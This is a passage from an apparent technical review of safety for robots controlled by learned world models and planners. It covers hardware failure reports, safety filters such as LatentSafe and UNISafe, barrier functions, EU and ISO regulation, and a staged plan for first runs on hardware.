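At the start of each session, an engineer can have the robot repeat a short standard movement and compare the model's prediction errors with those from the day it was approved. Time stamps at the sensor and the motor show whether the delay between them has changed. The same check is needed after any change in payload or flooring.

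### Limits that hold only on average

Some planners keep the expected number of safety violations below a limit, which allows a few very bad runs if the others are good. Limiting the share of time steps with a violation has a similar weakness. If each step has a 1% chance of a violation, independent of the others, about 63% of 100-step runs contain at least one, and a single collision may damage the robot beyond repair.

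A guarantee from Cao and Bansal shows how little such a statement can promise. Their method draws a region around each predicted state, meant to contain the state that follows. With the settings from their hardware experiment, at least 75% of runs should have no more than

0.2 + 0.25 + 17/T

of their steps outside the region, where T is the number of steps. For a ten-second run at 15 Hz, that is 56%. The guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble the ones used for calibration. Their method did much better than this in practice, and they say themselves that it gives no formal guarantee of safety. A bound on the share of errors can't rule out that they occur just as the arm passes a person's hand.

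Test results should include the number of runs with at least one violation and the severity of the worst violation, because an average over time steps shows neither.

### Harm beyond the horizon

A plan can look safe because it ends before the harm happens. The robot that stops in 0.6 seconds needs a horizon of at least 30 steps at 50 Hz to predict its own stop, and 55 steps if it is moving at 2 m/s. *Optimal Control with Learned Critics under Unmodeled State Dependencies* (2026) reports a planner with a one-second horizon that failed to detect early enough that a pendulum would swing up and cause a crash. Its learned model was also biased, so the short horizon wasn't the only cause. Adding a learned estimate of what happens after the plan ends made the motion more cautious and raised the success rate to 79%.

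A short horizon is sometimes enough. *Robust walking based on MPC with viability guarantees* (2020) describes two ways to keep a walking robot's planned motion from diverging. The planner can minimise a measure of the body's motion over a long enough horizon, or it can plan only two footsteps ahead and require the state to stay inside the viability kernel of a simplified robot model. The second option needs much less computation, but the kernel is exact only for the simplified model.

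An engineer can test whether a planning horizon is long enough by taking the last predicted state of many stored plans and simulating the robot's fallback, such as braking or sitting down, from each one. If the fallback fails from some of those states, the planner has been accepting plans that leave the robot unable to recover.

### Failures on real robots

*GPU based Path Integral Control with Learned Dynamics* (Williams, Rombokas and Daniel, 2015) reports trials in which a 19-gram quadrotor flew laps around three obstacles, using a learned model that also estimated its own uncertainty. When the planner ignored the uncertainty, the quadrotor completed four of seven trials, hit an obstacle in one and left the flight area in two. This setting had the lowest average cost of all those tested, but the average included only the four completed trials, so comparing costs alone would have favored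 the most dangerous planner.

With the uncertainty included, the quadrotor consistently completed the course. Its average distance from the obstacles at the closest passes also rose, from 0.19 metres to about 0.3. Seven trials are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the added clearance fits the explanation that the planner had been flying closer to the obstacles than its model's accuracy justified.

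*Low Level Control of a Quadrotor with Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Drew and colleagues, 2019) describes physical wear on a 27-gram quadrotor that learned to hover for up to six seconds from three minutes of data. Flights often ended when the quadrotor drifted into something or tilted by more than 40 degrees, and an emergency stop then cut the motors. After a collision, the motor settings needed for hovering shifted by more than 10%, which made the model less accurate. The gyroscope also became noisier over the quadrotor's life, and the team abandoned a series of flights at 75 Hz because the quadrotor no longer took off cleanly after repeated collisions. They don't give a total number of collisions. The learned model didn't cause all of them, since the quadrotor's standard controller also drifted into failure after a similar time when it had no outside position data.

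While MoDem was learning to push an object up a slope with the Franka arm, the arm pressed too hard on the slope and triggered a safety fault within the first two exploration episodes. This happened despite fixed limits on speed, acceleration and torque. Lancaster and colleagues judged the planner too unsafe to evaluate further on hardware. Their detailed violation counts come from simulation, where a violation meant exceeding the robot's torque limits or pressing with more than 100 newtons. The counts show which planner uses more force, but they don't measure damage.

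In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (2017), a pilot took over a real quadrotor whenever a crash seemed imminent, and the algorithm counted each intervention as a collision. The quadrotor had far fewer recorded collisions when the planner allowed for uncertainty, especially at high speed, but it took longer to learn the task. During its training, ANYmal D crashed only in simulation.

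The worst damage in these reports is to the motors and sensors of a quadrotor that fits in a hand. The same collision with a 75-kilogram machine could injure someone. The reports are weak evidence about larger robots because the experiments used light machines, emergency stops and people ready to step in, and because laboratories have more reason to publish successes than failures.

### Does frequent replanning make model error harmless?

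A planner that measures the state 50 times a second corrects most errors before they grow. Kuntz and Rawlings prove that, under standard conditions and with a quadratic cost, a replanning controller still brings the system exactly to its target if the model error is small enough. The dynamics must be smooth, and the target must remain a resting point despite the error. The theorem allows for limits on the commands, but it doesn't cover obstacles. It also doesn't cover a foot striking the ground, because the dynamics of that contact aren't smooth.

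Replanning also can't shorten the braking distance. Even with no delay, the robot in the stopping example needs 0.25 metres to brake and another 0.10 metres to allow for prediction error during the half second of braking. Removing the delay therefore reduces the required clearance only from 0.47 metres to 0.35.

Near an obstacle, replanning more often can make a robot more vulnerable to measurement errors. *Hybrid MPC* (Tuna, Sanfelice and colleagues, 2007) considers a vehicle that can pass an obstacle on either side. In front of the obstacle is a line where the planner's choice switches from left to right. If a small measurement error makes the vehicle appear to be on the other side of that line, the planner switches sides, and another error can switch it back. The paper proves that errors no larger than the distance travelled in one step can keep the vehicle near the line indefinitely or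 make it crash. At 1 m/s, that distance is 10 centimetres with ten plans a second and 2 centimetres with fifty, so smaller errors can cause the problem when the planner replans more often. The proof uses the worst possible sequence of errors, which random noise would seldom produce for long. A planner that keeps its previous choice unless a new one is clearly better is less vulnerable.

*Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (Grimm, Messina and colleagues, 2003) gives more extreme cases, in which arbitrarily small disturbances prevent a replanning controller from ever reaching its target. This can happen when the planner treats limits on the state as absolute, or when it must reach a set region within a short horizon. The examples are constructed, but a robot's planner can have the same kind of limit, such as a ban on entering the space around an obstacle.

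The hardware results also count against the objection. The quadrotor that failed three of its seven trials replanned every 20 milliseconds, and MoDem chose a new action every 80 milliseconds. Fast replanning still helps, because it shortens the delay and removes accumulated error. Whether it is fast enough depends on how quickly the robot can reach a state it cannot recover from, which may take only a few control steps if the robot is close to tipping over.

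## Safeguards between the planner and the motors

A planner can choose a harmful command even when its world model is good, so engineers put safeguards between the planner and the motors. The safeguards closest to the motors rely on the fewest assumptions and should keep working when the world model is wrong. Those closer to the planner can prevent more kinds of harm, but they depend on predictions.

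### Limits that need no learned model

Motor electronics can cap torque directly. Many policies send target positions, though, and a simple controller at each joint turns them into torque:

torque = stiffness × (target − measured position) − damping × joint speed

A target far from the joint's measured position makes the joint jerk, because part of the motor torque is the stiffness multiplied by that distance. With a stiffness of 80 newton-metres per radian, keeping the target within 0.1 radians of the measured position limits that part to 8 newton-metres. Limits on joint angles keep a leg from hitting the robot's own body. Speed limits matter because the energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed. A 75-kilogram robot has 37.5 joules of kinetic energy at 1 m/s but only 2.3 at 0.25 m/s.

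All these limits depend on working sensors and motor electronics. They also apply to one joint or one moment at a time, so a robot can fall over while every joint is within its limits. The Franka arm that MoDem controlled triggered a safety fault despite limits on speed, acceleration and torque.

To protect the A1's motors, Wu and colleagues used a Butterworth filter, which passes slow changes in the commands and suppresses fast ones. The filter also delays the commands. With an assumed cutoff of 5 Hz, a second-order Butterworth filter delays slow changes by about 45 milliseconds, nearly a full step at the A1's 20 Hz control rate. Engineers need to include this delay when they calculate how much clearance the robot needs. If the smoothing comes after a safety filter, it also delays the safety filter's corrections, so the safety filter's predictions have to account for the smoothing.

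An emergency stop cuts power to the motors or brakes them when a person presses a button or a measurement crosses a threshold. It is suitable only when stopping is safe, which is not the case for a quadrotor in the air. With a button, the supervisor's reaction time adds to the delay before the robot brakes.

The rectangular boundary that Li and colleagues set for ANYmal D's data collection needs no learned model either, because the program predicts the robot's end point by adding up the commanded velocity over time. This assumes that the robot walks as commanded and that its position estimate is right. The estimate combined leg movements with laser scans, a method that drifts. If the estimate is half a metre off, the boundary is also half a metre off until someone re-centres it. The check also covers only the end point, so it can miss a robot that walks and turns at the same time, following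 an arc that leaves the rectangle and comes back.

### A backup plan for every command

A predictive safety filter lets a command through only if the robot could still reach safety afterwards. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, describe one that works in a cycle:

1. Take the command that the policy or planner proposes.
2. Search for sequences of N commands that keep every predicted state within the limits and end in a terminal set, a small set of states where a simple controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely.
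3. Choose the sequence whose first command is closest to the proposed one, and execute that first command.
4. If no such sequence exists, continue towards the terminal set along the last valid plan, correcting it on the way.

The filter passes a safe command unchanged. For a wheeled robot, the terminal set could be the states where it is standing still, and for a legged robot, those where it is sitting on the ground. *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a 2021 survey, adds that the plan can instead return to states the robot has already visited safely. Because the plan has to end somewhere safe, the filter also protects against harm beyond its horizon.

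A wrong model could make the backup plan fail, so Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits along the plan. If a limit is scaled to 1, the predicted state at step i has to stay below 1 − εᵢ, where

εᵢ = ε(1 − (√ρ)ⁱ)/(1 − √ρ)

Here ε is the first reduction, and ρ is smaller when feedback can correct deviations faster. With the paper's settings of ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99, the limits shrink by 2% after one step, 20% after ten and 38% at the end of a 20-step plan. They would shrink to zero by the end of a 58-step plan.

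With the filter, the system provably stays within its limits at all times with a chosen probability, provided that it starts with a valid plan, feedback can correct small deviations from any plan, and the model error is small enough. The theorem doesn't give a threshold for the error, and the paper suggests finding one by simulation. The filter can also restrict its plans to states where the model's estimated error is low.

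Their test used a simulated pendulum that had to swing upright without going more than five degrees past vertical. With the filter, the learning method mastered the task in 30 seconds without breaking the limit, and the filter intervened less as the model improved. Without the filter, the same method broke the limit. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that small deviations from the assumptions can make such a filter fail. They add a relaxed version of the search that always has a solution and leads the system back to states where the original search works.

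Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, describe model predictive shielding, which takes less computation than searching for a plan at every step. It simulates one fixed backup policy after the proposed command and switches to that policy if the simulation fails. Near a limit, a filter can also switch rapidly between the proposed command and its own. The filter in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) reduces this switching by penalising fast changes in the commands.

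### Barrier functions and tubes

A control barrier function needs to look only one step ahead. It gives each state x a number b(x) that is positive inside a safe set and zero at its edge. For a command u and dynamics f, Schoellig and colleagues give the condition

b(f(x, u)) − b(x) ≥ −α(b(x))

where α sets how fast b may shrink. With α(b) = 0.02b, it can fall by at most 2% per step and never becomes negative. The filter executes the command closest to the proposed one that satisfies the inequality. This is fast, but finding a suitable b for a nonlinear robot is generally difficult.

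With a learned model f̂, the real next state may be less safe than the predicted one. If the model's one-step error is at most e, and b changes by at most K per unit of change in the state, the filter has to require

b(f̂(x, u)) − b(x) ≥ −α(b(x)) + Ke

Suppose a robot that can change speed instantly drives towards a wall under 50 Hz control, and let b be its distance from the wall in metres. At speed v it gets 0.02v closer per step, so with α(b) = 0.02b and a perfect model it may drive at up to b metres per second. Allowing for a model error of up to 2 millimetres per step lowers that limit to b − 0.1. If the model is in fact exact, the robot stops 10 centimetres from the wall. If the floor pushes it 2 millimetres forward at every step, the filter commands it to reverse once it is closer than that, and it still never touches the wall. For a robot that needs room to brake, b must instead be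 the distance from the wall minus the stopping distance.

Robust planning, also called tube planning, applies a similar margin to a whole plan. The planner computes a path with the model, and a feedback controller pulls the real robot back towards it. If feedback multiplies any deviation by c at each step and the model adds an error of at most e, the bound on compounding error applies with c in place of the growth factor L. When c is below 1, the robot stays within a tube of radius e/(1 − c) around the path. For e = 1 centimetre and c = 0.8, the radius is 5 centimetres, so the planner keeps the path at least that far from every obstacle. It also reserves some motor force for the corrections. If feedback can't bring c below 1, the tube keeps growing, and soon no plan can keep clear of the obstacles. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) uses tubes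 to build backup plans for a safety filter.

All of these margins depend on e, the largest error the model can make. Engineers can measure errors only in states the robot has visited, and a policy that is still learning keeps reaching new ones.

### Exploring safely while the model learns

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues, 2017) starts with a controller that works in a small region around a resting point. A Lyapunov function, which resembles the energy of a ball in a bowl, defines the region. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an error interval to each prediction, predicts the next state. If, for every state in the region, even the highest-energy state in the predicted interval has less energy than the current one, the robot can't leave the region. The robot then collects data inside the region where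 the model is least certain. As the intervals shrink, a larger region can be proved safe.

With high probability, the robot never leaves the safe region during learning. This guarantee requires intervals that contain the true dynamics, a known Lyapunov function, a controller that is safe from the start, and smooth dynamics, which rules out hard foot contacts. The method checks the energy condition on a grid of states. At 100 points per variable, the simulated pendulum used in the experiment would need 10,000 checks for its two variables, while the 45 numbers in ANYmal D's observation would need 10⁹⁰. Wabersich and Zeilinger add that such certificates apply to one task, whereas their filter works with any policy.

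SafeDreamer and ActSafe are newer methods that use neural network models and can learn from camera images. SafeDreamer adds predictions of safety costs to a Dreamer world model and trains or plans to keep the expected cost below a limit. ActSafe explores where its model is uncertain, but only when pessimistic predictions of the cost stay below the limit. Its theoretical guarantee assumes smooth dynamics and well-calibrated uncertainty, which a neural network doesn't ensure. Both methods limit the expected cost, so a few bad runs are still possible. The papers that introduced them reported results only from simulation.

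### Filters inside a latent world model

Some harms, such as spilling the contents of a bag, are hard to describe with positions and distances. A latent safety filter learns to recognise them from labelled recordings. A classifier estimates the safety margin l(z) of each latent state z, and imagined rollouts train the safety value V one step at a time:

V(z) = the smaller of l(z) and the highest V that any action can reach next

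At each step, the filter predicts the latent state the proposed action would lead to. If that state's V is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, a separate safety policy takes over.

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) tested such a filter, LatentSafe, on a real arm holding an open bag of sweets. When a person steering the arm tried to pull the bag up sharply by its closed end, the safety policy took over. The world model had learned from 1,300 recordings, including 150 demonstrations of spills.

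LatentSafe has no protection where its model lacks data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show a model that had never seen a car enter a certain obstacle. When the imagined car drove into it, the car jumped to a safe place. Their filter, UNISafe, treats high uncertainty as a failure by replacing the margin with

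the smaller of l(z) and κ(ε − u)

where u is the disagreement between ensemble members and κ is a scaling constant. The margin is negative whenever u exceeds ε. Unlike a penalty subtracted from the reward, this can't be offset by a high reward elsewhere. The threshold ε comes from held-out recordings and keeps false alarms rare in familiar situations. It doesn't bound how many dangerous situations the filter misses.

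Seo and colleagues tested the filters on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three, using 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe, with the variance of the ensemble's predictions as u | 54% | 18% | 28% |

UNISafe halved the failures, but one attempt in five still failed. The version in the last row had slightly fewer failures but left many more tasks unfinished.

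On a real Franka arm playing the block-stacking game Jenga, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse. Fewer of the replays ended in a collapse with UNISafe than with LatentSafe. The researchers say UNISafe doesn't guarantee zero failures and assumes the robot starts in a familiar, safe state.

Cao and Bansal's filter uses the model's observed prediction error instead of disagreement. After each step, it measures the distance between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder infers from the new observation. Recent distances set the radius of a region around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest V in that region. The filter therefore becomes more conservative as soon as the model's predictions start to fail.

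In the hardware test, a Franka arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. Four filters each ran on 20 failed and 20 successful recordings in each of three conditions, 480 runs in all. In familiar conditions, every filter prevented many of the failures. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, LatentSafe prevented few failures, while UNISafe and the new filter still prevented many. When the camera images were ten steps old, about two thirds of a second, the best of the other filters prevented only half as many failures as the new one. The new filter took 40 milliseconds per step, about twice as long as the others but within the 67 milliseconds available.

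These results show that latent filters can prevent failures on real arms. But the Jenga and tomato tests both replayed fixed actions, so no policy or planner responded when the filter intervened. In Cao and Bansal's simulated tests, where a policy did respond, their filter had fewer failures than LatentSafe under changed conditions but left more tasks unfinished.

### Does the filter share the model's mistakes?

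If a world model predicts firm ground on a slippery floor, a filter that uses the same model will approve the step. A planner makes this worse because its search favors plans that the model overrates. In a similar failure, Cao and Bansal's simulated car crashed because the ensemble made a wrong prediction with high confidence. Their filter reacts only after at least one bad prediction, which may be too late for a robot close to tipping over.

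One option is to give the filter its own model. An encoder can give a safe state and a dangerous one the same code, and a filter that reads only the code has to treat them alike. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) group similar codes and actions into cells and measure the share of safe actions that fall into a cell with at least one dangerous action. If 150 of 1,000 safe actions fall into such cells, a filter that makes one decision per cell has to refuse at least 15% of the safe actions to block every recorded dangerous action.

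In a visual navigation task, one study compared a classifier on top of an unchanged world model, a world model trained with safety labels, and a separate encoder trained only on those labels. The separate encoder had the smallest overlap. Its filter blocked the fewest safe actions and let the planner reach the most goals.

A second encoder can recover details that the first one dropped, but not details missing from the camera image. Detecting those takes another sensor, such as a laser scanner or a bumper. Suppose the planner's model misses 2% of collisions and a second check also misses 2%. If their errors are independent, together they miss only 0.04%, but if they miss the same collisions, the second check adds nothing. Two networks trained on the same recordings are likely to share many errors. The planner also shouldn't use the second check's output to improve its plans, or it will find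 plans that both the model and the check overrate.

Calibration can limit how often a filter accepts a dangerous action. Engineers run the filter on dangerous actions held out from training and set its threshold so that a new one passes with a probability of at most δ. This works for any filter, although a poor one will refuse many safe actions. Mootz and colleagues show that the method needs at least 1/δ − 1 recorded dangerous actions, which is 19 for a 5% limit and 99 for 1%. The limit applies to each dangerous action separately, so if a planner proposes 20 of them independently, a filter with a 5% limit has up to a 64% chance of accepting at least one. New dangerous actions must also resemble the recorded ones, and they may not if the floor is wet or the planner exploits the filter's errors.

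The most dependable safeguard is probably a simple backup, such as braking or sitting down, that doesn't use the world model. Engineers can measure its reliability directly by triggering it from many states. The robot still has to switch to the backup in time, and if only the learned filter can trigger the switch, the shared error remains. A distance sensor or tilt limit that triggers the backup independently avoids this problem for the harms it can detect.

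### What standards and law require

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, covers safety functions such as emergency stops and speed monitoring, and how reliable they must be. A common requirement for these functions, performance level d, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. A learned component that performs a safety function would have to meet that limit. Testing alone could hardly show that it does, since this would take about three million hours without such a failure for 95% confidence.

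The European Union's Machinery Regulation is due to apply from 20 January 2027. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an independent body must assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the same applies to such systems built into a machine, and that manufacturers can assess most other machinery themselves.

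It isn't obvious whether this covers a network that stops learning before the robot is sold. Intertek (2025) argues that it probably does, because the network's behaviour evolved during training. Intertek is a certification company and would benefit from that reading.

The EU's AI Act would have added requirements on data and quality management, but a 2026 amendment removed machinery from its directly applicable high-risk rules. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) says the European Commission has until August 2028 to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. Ståhl and Romani, who represent the European Trade Union Confederation, object to the gap. Manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but the European Parliament's overview *AI Act*, updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for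 high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

A manufacturer can reduce this uncertainty by using conventional, certified components for the required safety functions and adding the learned filter as an extra layer.

### First runs on hardware

Engineers can introduce a planner to the robot in stages and decide before each stage what will make them stop.

| Stage | What the engineers do | They stop if |
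|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulation | Run the planner with all safeguards while varying friction, payload, motor strength and delay | The backup fails from any state that the filter accepted |
| 2. Live data without control | Let a trusted controller move the robot while the planner and filter only record what they would have done | Prediction errors exceed the assumed limit e, or a command would have come too late |
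| 3. Restrained robot | Trigger every limit, emergency stop and backup on purpose, then let the planner move the robot at reduced torque | A safeguard doesn't respond, or the joints oscillate |
| 4. Slow runs | Run at a quarter of the intended speed in a bounded area, with a person at the emergency stop | The robot falls, hits something, leaves the area or comes closer to an obstacle than the plan allowed |
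| 5. Faster runs | Raise the speed in small steps and recalculate the required clearance each time | Any earlier criterion applies, or the filter intervenes much more often than at the previous speed |

After a stop, the engineers find the cause and repeat at least the previous stage. In stage 2, they measure the model's errors while the trusted controller chooses the movements, so they have to measure e again in stage 4, when the planner chooses them. After thirty runs without a failure at one speed, the true failure rate could still be about 10%. That may be acceptable for a small robot on foam mats, but not for a heavy one near people.

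Updating the model or policy can invalidate earlier results, so the engineers should repeat stage 2 and some slow runs after each update. They can't do this when a robot learns continuously, as the A1 did in *DayDreamer*. For such a robot, the limits on torque, speed and work area have to be strict enough to prevent serious harm whatever the policy commands.
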